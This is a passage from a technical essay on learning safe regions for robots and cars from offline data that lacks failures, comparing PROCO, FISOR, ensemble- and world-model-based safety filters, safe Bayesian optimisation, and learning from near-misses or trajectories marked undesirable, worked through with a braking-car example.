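Q_h(s,a) ≥ (1 − γᵗ) h_min + γᵗ E[h_t] − γᵗ t K δ

E[h_t] is the expected value of h after t steps under the true dynamics, and t is the step at which this value is highest. δ bounds the model's one-step prediction error, where 0 means the predicted and true distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. K converts a difference between distributions into a difference in expected h. The first two terms are the same as in the earlier formula for a state a known number of steps from failure. The last term is new and grows with the number of steps because model errors accumulate.

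With FISOR's labels of −1 and 25, K is 26. Suppose that δ is 0.05. From 9.5 m at 10 m/s, the car passes the wall after 16 steps, and the bound is about 3.4, compared with 21 for a perfect model. At 20 steps, the bound is −1, so it no longer shows that the state is infeasible. (Xue and colleagues measure δ as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can be much smaller than the distance used here when errors are small. Their version of the bound therefore needs a conversion before anyone puts numbers into it.)

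If a stricter cost function treats everything within 3 m of the wall as unsafe, the car at 9.5 m reaches an unsafe state after 9 steps instead of 16, and the bound rises to about 12. But the boundary also moves 3 m farther from the wall at every speed, for example from 10 m to 13 m at 10 m/s.

### How much the repair achieved

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three of the methods that had failed on the 17 tasks without unsafe data:

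| Method | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Tasks passed alone | Tasks passed with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 0.14 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.11 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 0.19 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

They report safety improvements of more than 400 per cent, and more than 1,000 per cent for FISOR. These figures are the fall in average cost as a percentage of the permitted limit. Relative to its original value, FISOR's cost fell by about 94 per cent. FISOR still failed only the Point robot's two Button tasks.

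The original reward of 0.50 came from policies that broke the rules on every task, so FISOR trained on the full logs is a fairer comparison. On the nine tasks that both teams tested, FISOR with PROCO had an average cost of 0.36, almost the same as the 0.35 that Zheng and colleagues reported with all the failures available. Rewards were also close where earlier figures allow a comparison, at 0.03 against 0.06 on Car Goal 2 and −0.03 against −0.02 on Car Button 1. Much of the lost reward was probably available only to policies that broke the rules. Even so, the safe policies accomplished little, with an average normalised reward of 0.05 on the six tasks with the car robot.

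Xue and colleagues also compared PROCO's feasibility values with those of an "oracle", a FISOR critic trained on many additional unsafe samples. The two mostly agreed, and PROCO almost never accepted a state that the oracle rejected. But the oracle is itself an estimate, and when FISOR's region was wrong in the Dubins car test, it was too small.

Versions of the method with one part changed show where the improvement came from:

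| Version of FISOR with PROCO | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No dynamics model, only relabelled logged steps | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Logged steps not relabelled | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No random noise in the simulated actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Prompt does not ask for a stricter rule | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No testing and revision of the cost function | 0.15 | 1.45 |
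| All simulated steps kept, and used for reward and policy as well | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Relabelling the log with the written rule cut FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27 without any simulation. The dynamics model cut it further to 0.60, which brought the average below the limit. The rule achieved most of the reduction because the logs still contained the steps just before each deleted accident. Under a slightly stricter rule, many of those steps count as violations, so the critic again has violations to learn from.

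PROCO uses the simulated steps sparingly because using all of them for every part of training cut reward by almost two thirds and left safety unchanged (last row). Xue and colleagues suggest that accumulated model errors destabilised the value estimates.

Simulating more than one step ahead made the results worse. The average cost was 0.87 with two steps and 4.41 with five. The increase came entirely from the 12 navigation tasks, where the average cost rose from 0.79 to 6.18. On the five speed-limit tasks, it stayed below 0.2. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the speed-limit tasks having dynamics that are easier to learn.

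The choice of language model mattered less. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average cost of 0.61, about the same as GPT o4-mini, and DeepSeek R1 gave 0.97. Removing the instruction to act as an expert programmer raised the cost only to 0.68. PROCO's simulated data also helped methods that limit the expected total cost, but they were still unsafe. CPQ's average cost fell from 17.58 to 4.33, and BCQ-Lagrange's from 8.66 to 3.08.

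### A log that never comes close

PROCO could learn much less from the gentle drivers' log, because each simulated failure has to start from a logged state and reach an unsafe one in a single step. The drivers brake at 2 m/s² and are 4 cm from the wall 0.2 s before they stop. A car that releases its brakes can pass the wall within one step only from those last 4 cm, where it is moving at 0.4 m/s or less. The simulated failures would therefore all be low-speed bumps, and would give the critic no information about a car 12 m away at 10 m/s.

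Making the rule stricter creates a different problem. Suppose a typical trip has 50 steps of cruising and 50 of braking. To flag at least 10 per cent of the safe steps, as PROCO requires, a cost function based on distance has to label every state within about 1 m of the wall unsafe. Every trip ends in that zone, and with FISOR's labels the operator carries the violation back 324 steps, so every logged state becomes infeasible. The range of 10 to 30 per cent suits logs in which robots sometimes pass close to a hazard and move on, but not logs in which drivers always stop next to it.

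One could simulate further ahead instead. A car that coasts from 25 m at 10 m/s needs 25 steps to reach the wall, five times the simulation length at which PROCO's navigation results had already collapsed. The simulation also has to predict how the car responds to commands that don't appear in the logs.

### When the ensemble agrees on the wrong answer

Suppose a dynamics model trained on gentle braking learns that the car slows down in proportion to the command, so it predicts 5 m/s² for a command of 5 m/s². But the road is damp and allows only 3.5 m/s². The true stopping distance from 10 m/s is 100/(2 × 3.5), or 14.3 m, while the model gives 10 m. A planner that relies on the model will accept every state from 10 m to 14.3 m from the wall, and all of them are falsely safe. A car that brakes fully from 12 m still hits the wall at 4 m/s. At 20 m/s, the falsely safe stretch is 17 m long. Relying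 on the data sheet leads to the same error if nobody allows for the damp road.

PROCO's worst-of-five rule is meant to protect against such errors, and it works if at least one of the networks predicts weaker braking. Xue and colleagues' strongest theorem assumes that the ensemble's predictions include the true next state for every state and action. They acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice.

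Whether the networks would disagree depends on how they extrapolate. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, a 2024 paper on medical prediction, reports that networks behave mostly linearly outside their training data. Small differences between them at the edge of the data then grow into disagreement farther away. For example, if all five networks are accurate at 2 m/s², where the data are dense, their predictions of the extra braking from a harder command might vary by 2 per cent either way. For a command of 5 m/s², they would then predict between 4.94 and 5.06 m/s², and stopping distances of 9.9 m to 10.1 m. The spread is 0.2 m, but the error is 4.3 m. Data from additional gentle trips would narrow the spread further without reducing the error.

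For one network to predict 3.5 m/s², its slope in the logged range would have to be half the true slope, which could happen with a small or noisy log. The networks would also disagree if a few drivers had braked hard enough for the tyres to begin slipping, because each network would fit the bend differently. So the ensemble is most likely to give a warning when the log already contains some evidence of the road's limit.

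Evidence from other fields also suggests caution about ensemble uncertainty estimates. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) found that an ensemble followed the pattern of errors outside its training data better than most alternatives, but was overconfident at the border of the data. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) suggests that, far outside the data, an ensemble's networks may have too little information to differ meaningfully, so their outputs converge and the ensemble understates the uncertainty. Neither study concerns vehicles, but these failures occur at or beyond the edge of the training data, where the feasibility boundary also lies.

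### Filters that treat disagreement as danger

Some recent safety filters for robots treat disagreement within an ensemble as a hazard. Like the filter for the bag of sweets, they work with the latent states of a world model. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train an ensemble to predict the next latent state. They score each transition by how much the networks disagree, separating this from the ordinary randomness that each network expects, and count any transition that scores above a threshold as a failure. Their filter, UNISafe, then computes a feasibility value and uses it to keep the robot away from both recorded failures and unfamiliar transitions.

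The threshold is set so that trips like the logged ones rarely exceed it, which limits false alarms on familiar trips. This does not limit the share of dangerous transitions that stay below the threshold, because the calibration data contain only familiar transitions.

One of their tests used no failures at all. A Dubins car had to stay inside a corridor, and the world model learned from 1,000 trips that never left it. Seo and colleagues compared the filter with the true safe region for several thresholds:

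| Threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on held-out trips | 93% | 95% |
| Higher by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| Lower by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |

The calibrated filter was accurate, but it accepted 93 per cent of the safe states only because the trips had covered nearly all of the corridor. As in the room with the square obstacle, the data reached close to the boundary of the safe region. The second row shows how quickly protection is lost when the threshold is too high.

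In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The task policy failed in 41 per cent of runs without a filter. A filter trained only on successful runs reduced the failure rate to 28 per cent, and UNISafe, which was trained on both successes and failures, reduced it to 20 per cent. Seo and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar situations from successes alone is not enough in complex settings.

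On the gentle drivers' log, the filter has no way to arrive at a boundary of 14.3 m, and its result would depend on how the networks extrapolate. If their predictions for hard braking disagree, the filter treats an emergency stop as a failure, and the boundary stays near 25 m. If the predictions agree, the filter accepts the predicted stop, and the boundary moves to 10 m.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a case much like the damp road. They trained a world model on 1,500 trips of a simulated Dubins car, then added a slippery zone where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The positions and commands were all familiar, and only the car's response to them had changed. The ensemble's disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

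Their own filter measures the error directly by comparing, at every step, the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new camera image. The size of recent errors sets the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value inside that ball. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

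This works if the model's error becomes visible while a safe action is still available, which would not happen on the damp road. The predictions are accurate as long as the car brakes gently, so the errors stay small and the ball shrinks. The first large error comes when the car brakes fully and loses 0.35 m/s in a step instead of 0.5 m/s. If the car followed the model and waited until 10 m to brake, it was already 4.3 m too late. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and provides no formal guarantee of safety. They do prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius of the ball. With their settings for a simulated robot arm, the bound is 47 steps in a 100-step run.

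The two signals detect different problems. In Cao and Bansal's tests with a real arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin, UNISafe prevented many failures when the arm threw the tomato suddenly, because the action was unfamiliar. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the older filters rescued half as many runs as the new filter. UNISafe was overcautious in the simulated arm task, where it kept classifying ordinary states as unfamiliar until the arm stalled.

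Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, plan against the worst plausible next state instead of the expected one. They build a set of plausible next states around the world model's learned distribution, calibrate the set's size on data, and exclude states that look unlike the training data. In hardware tests, their safety filter reduced failures from 44 to 13 per cent. The set reflects uncertainty present in the training data, such as an egg that sometimes slides off a spatula and sometimes flips. A weak response to hard braking appears nowhere in the gentle drivers' log, so the set would include it only if the learned distribution happened to be wide enough.

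### Rules with a clause missing

A written rule can also be incomplete. Suppose the gentle drivers carry a tall load that tips over if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s², but the written rule mentions only the wall. An engineer calculates a boundary of 10 m from the rule and the data sheet, and the car learns to make emergency stops that tip the load. Adding the missing clause moves the boundary to 16.7 m. The omission doesn't show up in the log because no driver braked hard enough to tip the load.

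PROCO's retained failures would help only if some of them involved a tipped load. Even then, the feedback in its examples contains only the percentage of unsafe steps that the function caught and a request for a more conservative function, without identifying the steps it missed. The language model might respond by widening the margin around the wall, which would not solve the problem.

Without failures to test against, the only measure left is the share of safe steps that a rule flags. This shows how strict the rule is, but not whether it covers every hazard. In the box-pushing task, a function that ignored pillars could still flag 10 to 30 per cent of the safe steps if it kept the robot far enough from the other hazards. Safe logs can, however, suggest that a rule is too broad, for example if it forbids states that drivers visited thousands of times without harm.

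Some rules depend on quantities that are missing from the recording. Xue and colleagues note that PROCO can use a rule only if the state contains, directly or indirectly, the quantities the rule refers to, and that PROCO does not work with camera images. Filters based on world models have a similar limit. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what is preserved by the encoder, the network that compresses the images. If the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe state the same latent state, the filter makes the same decision for both. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s with 12 m left to stop can do so on a dry road but not on a damp one. If its recorder does not register the road surface, both situations are recorded as the same state, and the filter has to accept both or reject both.

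## Collecting data near the boundary

Proving that the brakes reach 5 m/s² on a particular road requires braking hard there and measuring the deceleration, because no written rule or learned model can prove it. A new observation narrows down the candidate safe regions only if the regions that still fit the log predict different results for it. Additional gentle stops would not help, because those regions all predict the same result for them.

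### Testing where the candidates disagree

Suppose a map shows the wall, and the car's maximum braking deceleration is somewhere between 2 and 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the boundary is then between 10 m and 25 m from the wall. A test driver can approach at 10 m/s and brake as hard as possible from a chosen distance. If the car stops in time, the boundary is closer to the wall than that distance, and if it crashes, the boundary is farther away. Braking from the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it each time, so four tests narrow the interval from 15 m to 0.94 m.

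| World | Braking starts at (m) | Crashes | Boundary must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm brakes (10 m) | 17.5, 13.75, 11.88, 10.94 | 0 | 10 and 10.94 m |
| Damp road (14.3 m) | 17.5, 13.75, 15.63, 14.69 | 1 | 13.75 and 14.69 m |
| Fading brakes (25 m) | 17.5, 21.25, 23.13, 24.06 | 4 | 24.06 and 25 m |

If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, this search causes two crashes on average. With fading brakes, the car hits the wall at 5.5 m/s in the first test. The search is efficient because each test halves the interval, but this also gives each test an even chance of failing.

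The driver can avoid the risk by measuring the stopping distance instead of only whether the car hit the wall. From 40 m, every candidate predicts a safe stop, but the predicted stopping distance is 10 m with firm brakes, 14.3 m on a damp road and 25 m with fading brakes, so one emergency stop there is enough to tell them apart. The driver can also check that the wall exists by creeping up to the mark at walking pace.

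This shortcut assumes that the road near the wall is like the road 40 m away. If the last few metres are slippery, or if the car carries a load that shifts in a way nobody measured, the tests have to move closer to the boundary.

### Approaching from the safe side

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of a system when each trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses the model's uncertainty to choose the next one. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, added the requirement that every trial must score above a safety threshold. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, works as follows:

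1. Start from at least one setting that is already known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This model gives a predicted score for every untried setting and a range of plausible scores around it.
3. Count an untried setting a′ as safe if some safe setting a satisfies l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0. Here l(a) is the lowest plausible score at a, measured from the threshold, and L is the steepest slope the true score can have.
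4. Among the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set or might be the best, try the one with the most uncertain score.

For the car, the setting is the distance at which full braking starts, and the score is the room left when the car stops. On a uniform road, braking one metre later leaves one metre less room. A cautious tester might set L = 2 in case the road gets worse towards the wall.

With firm brakes, a stop from 25 m leaves 15 m of room. The slope is at most 2, so starting 1 m closer to the wall reduces the room by at most 2 m. A stop from 17.5 m is therefore safe to try. It leaves 7.5 m of room, which makes 13.75 m safe, and the next stop makes 11.88 m safe. After four tests the safe set reaches 10.94 m, as in the bisection, but no test could have ended in a crash. On the damp road, four tests bring the safe set to within 0.7 m of the boundary. With fading brakes, the car stops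 at the wall with no room left, so the safe set does not grow and testing ends.

Measurement error stops the search early. If the room left is known only to within 0.5 m, its lowest plausible value reaches zero at 10.5 m, and the tester cannot safely go further. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest reachable safe set this way, repeating the expansion step from the starting point with a fixed remaining uncertainty. Sui and colleagues guarantee only that SafeOpt converges to the best setting reachable under the safety constraint, which may be worse than the best safe setting overall. They tested it on synthetic data, movie recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation.

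The approach has since spread to robots. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several safety constraints at once and proves that the safe set must grow after a limited number of trials if it can grow. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tunes the controller of a small drone and notes that the most uncertain safe settings usually lie on the edge of the safe set, so the algorithm collects data there, where the gentle drivers' log has none.

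The protection holds only if L is large enough. Suppose oil covers the last 5 m before the wall, where the car can brake at only 1 m/s². Firm stops from 25 m and 17.5 m end before the oil, so the oil doesn't affect them. The rule with L = 2 then allows a test from 13.75 m, and the car slides into the wall at about 1.6 m/s. Once a stop ends on the oil, braking one metre later leaves 5 m less room, so L should have been 5. Five tests with L = 5 would have cleared distances down to 14.9 m without a crash, compared with a true boundary of 14 m.

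According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), some popular variants of SafeOpt don't use a slope limit to compute the safe set. The quadrotor method, for example, accepts any setting whose score is very likely to be above the threshold under its Gaussian process. The smoothness assumption is hidden in the model, which could assign just as high a probability of safety to 13.75 m after two clean stops. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) uses a Gaussian process to classify regions as safe or unsafe and proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, so some failures are still possible.

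The safe set also grows only into neighbouring settings. *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustic systems, notes that SafeOpt can miss safe regions separated from its starting set. For example, a car 9 m from the end of a wall can't stop in time, but a wide swerve might take it past the end. If every slight swerve hits the wall, a tester who starts from straight braking will never try the wide one.

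### Near-misses, interventions and crashes

An organisation that can't run tests can search its records for drivers who came close to the boundary unintentionally. Such events are rare in ordinary driving. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, run by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in the early 2000s, cars fitted with cameras and sensors covered about 2 million miles in about 43,000 hours. They recorded fewer than 100 crashes and about 760 near-crashes. If each near-crash lasts five seconds and the data has ten steps per second, about one step in 40,000 belongs to a near-crash. A learner that draws random batches of 256 steps would get a near-crash step about once every 160 batches.

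A common remedy is to sample the rare steps more often during training, but this can move the learned boundary. By default, FISOR's critic classifies a state as safe only if at least about 74 per cent of the logged actions there are safe. If 80 per cent are safe, sampling the failures twice as often lowers the share of safe actions in the training samples to 67 per cent, so the critic classifies the state as unsafe. Sampling all steps near the boundary more often, whether or not the trajectory ended in failure, leaves the shares unchanged.

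If a driver going 10 m/s narrowly avoids a crash by stopping from 12 m away, that state is feasible under those conditions, which rules out every boundary beyond 12 m. A crash from 12 m doesn't prove that the state is infeasible, because the driver may not have braked. Near-misses can therefore only enlarge the learned region, while crashes can shrink it too far if the learner labels a state unsafe when a bad action caused the crash.

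| Source | What it adds | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Operator interventions | States close to the boundary | The outcome is missing, and the timing depends on the operator's caution |
| Near-misses | Hard recoveries that worked | Only successful recoveries qualify |
| Staged tests | The best action from a chosen state, with measurements | Testers cover only hazards they thought of, often in good conditions |
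| Simulated crashes | Failures from any state, in any number | The simulator may have the wrong brakes or road |
| Trajectories marked as undesirable | Judgements that are hard to write as a rule | The mark does not show which step was wrong |

In 2017 Dhiraj Gandhi, Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta published the best-known attempt to collect failures on purpose. They flew a small indoor drone into objects about 11,500 times and trained a network to tell camera images recorded well before an impact from those recorded just before it. Deliberate crashes are practical when the machine is light and cheap and nobody is in the way, but most vehicles don't meet these conditions. Newer work can avoid the damage by crashing in a simulator or a learned model, as PROCO does.

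### How many failures are enough?

Xue and colleagues tested how the number of failures affects FISOR and PROCO. They added 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the benchmark's unsafe data to the safe steps of the 17 tasks. The table compares results with no unsafe data to averages over three random draws of 10 per cent of the unsafe data.

| Method | Unsafe data | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks passed |
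|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | none | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR | 10% | 0.44 | 6.90 | 1 or 2 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | none | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 10% | 0.14 | 0.75 | 11 of 17 |

Adding the first tenth of the failures to the training data cut FISOR's cost by only about a third. On the nine tasks that Zheng and colleagues also ran, its average cost was still 7.35, compared with the 0.35 they got using the full logs.

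As the share of unsafe data grew, PROCO's reward stayed about the same and its cost rose moderately. Xue and colleagues report that PROCO was much safer than FISOR when failures were scarce. The choice became a trade-off only with all the unsafe data, when PROCO was safer but earned somewhat less reward. FISOR therefore seems to need nearly all of the benchmark's many failures.

Not every learner needs that many failures. Xue and colleagues chose theirs at random, so many of them may have shown the same obvious mistakes. Wang and Zhang instead deliberately started trips near the obstacle for their Dubins car test. For the braking car, one failed emergency stop from 9.9 m and one successful stop from 10.1 m locate the boundary at 10 m/s better than thousands of crashes by drivers who never braked.

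### When the policy copies the failures

PROCO passed 11 tasks in each of the three draws when trained on a tenth of the failures, compared with 15 when trained on none, even though more information about danger should have made the policy safer. Xue and colleagues think the likely cause is the part of training that copies logged actions, because extra unsafe samples bias it towards unsafe actions.

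Suppose the log contains 21 visits to the state at 12 m and 10 m/s. In 20 of them a distracted driver held speed and crashed, and in one an alert driver braked fully and stopped. A policy trained to imitate the log will hold speed in this state about 95 per cent of the time, unless the critic is accurate enough to filter out the actions that led to crashes.

*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses failures only to train the critic. Their robot has a laser scanner and must reach a goal without a map. They recorded a competent navigation policy in a simulated 10 × 10 m room. They then sorted the episodes into successes and collisions and kept 200,000 steps at a ratio of nine to one.

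They then trained implicit Q-learning, the offline method that FISOR uses for its reward values. The reward function gives a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for a collision, so the critic learns low values for actions that led to crashes. The critic trains on both kinds of episode, while the policy imitates only the successful ones, with more weight on actions with high critic values.

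Wang and colleagues also limited how often the critic saw a collision. Although 10 per cent of the data came from collision episodes, only 1.5 per cent of each training batch did, or about 4 steps in 256. They chose this share to keep the robot from becoming too conservative. They compared four methods in the original room and two new ones:

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Collided in the hardest room |
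|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning, everything mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Failures for the critic only | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |

The method that mixed collisions into all of the training performed worst, even though it had the same data as the best method. This supports the explanation by Xue and colleagues. The benefit of using failures correctly is less certain. The best method collided 1.4 percentage points less often than the same algorithm trained on successes alone, which is within the variation between runs. It had about 10 fewer collisions than behaviour cloning in 450 runs.

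Wang and colleagues also ran the simulator-trained policy on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. They report that the policy finished its routes without a collision, while the other methods hit obstacles or got stuck. These demonstrations show that the policy can work outside the simulator but do not measure how often it fails.

PROCO keeps its simulated failures out of policy training, and doing the same with recorded failures would be a natural way to avoid the rise in cost. The drawback is that the policy then has no example of how to escape a state that only failed trips reached, even if the critic learns that the state is dangerous. Near-misses supply such examples, because a trip where the driver stopped from 12 m counts as a success and the policy can copy the hard braking.

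### Trajectories marked as undesirable

Sometimes a reviewer can tell that a whole drive was bad but not which step went wrong. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from such judgements. It uses a small set of trajectories marked undesirable and a large set of unmarked ones that earn high reward but break the rules to varying degrees. It uses no reward or cost labels.

OSIL first trains a cost model that gives each state and action a number from 0 to 1. It compares short pieces of trajectory, five steps long, from the two sets. If the predicted costs of the pieces add up to C_N for the undesirable one and C_U for the unmarked one, the model's probability that the undesirable piece is worse is

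exp(C_N) / (exp(C_N) + exp(C_U))

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, this probability is 0.88, and training pushes it towards 1. The comparison is sometimes wrong because some unmarked pieces are as bad as the undesirable ones, but Burnwal and colleagues argue that it is right on average. A second loss term gives steps from the same piece similar internal representations, which spreads information from the whole trajectory across neighbouring steps.

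The method then trains a critic to predict the total future cost. The policy copies the unmarked trajectories, while a penalty pushes it away from actions with a high predicted cost. The penalty gets stronger when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the logged ones. Since the unmarked set also contains bad trajectories, only this penalty discourages the policy from copying them.

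Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on three speed-limit tasks and three navigation tasks, using 50 undesirable trajectories for each. They report that it beat the best competing method by nearly 2.8 times overall and was comparably safe to CDT trained with the true rewards and costs. Their cost scale sets CDT's result to 0, so a method that scores near 0 is about as safe as CDT but may still violate the safety constraints.

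On the speed-limit tasks, OSIL did almost as well with its learned costs as with the true ones. On one navigation task the true costs gave better results, and on the other two the learned costs gave safe policies that earned less reward. On the task where a robot circles near a boundary, performance fell gradually as the undesirable set was cut from 50 trajectories to 20, 10 and 5, though OSIL stayed ahead of its competitors at every size.

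On the same task, they replaced a fifth of the undesirable trajectories with unmarked ones to imitate labelling mistakes. OSIL still beat the other methods, but its results got worse as the share of mistakes rose to half. This is a mild test because the unmarked trajectories on this task have about half the average cost of the undesirable ones. Marking a perfectly safe drive as undesirable would be a larger mistake.

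The method also failed when the undesirable set included low-reward trajectories as well as high-cost ones. Burnwal and colleagues tried this on two tasks, and none of the methods learned a safe policy on either. They explain that a robot can earn little reward in many ways, such as standing still or going in circles, and a few examples can't cover them all. So a reviewer would have to mark dangerous drives separately from slow or hesitant ones. Burnwal and colleagues also warn that the method can learn the reviewers' biases, and may fail to avoid any dangerous behaviour missing from the examples.

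Adding 50 drives that ended in a crash to the gentle drivers' log would give OSIL undesirable drives to compare with the unmarked ones. But if the distracted drivers in those crashes never braked, only the undesirable drives would contain states closer than 25 m to the wall at 10 m/s. The cost model could then treat closeness itself as unsafe and put the boundary back near 25 m. A few successful emergency stops among the unmarked drives would show that a car can be 12 m from the wall at that speed and still be safe.
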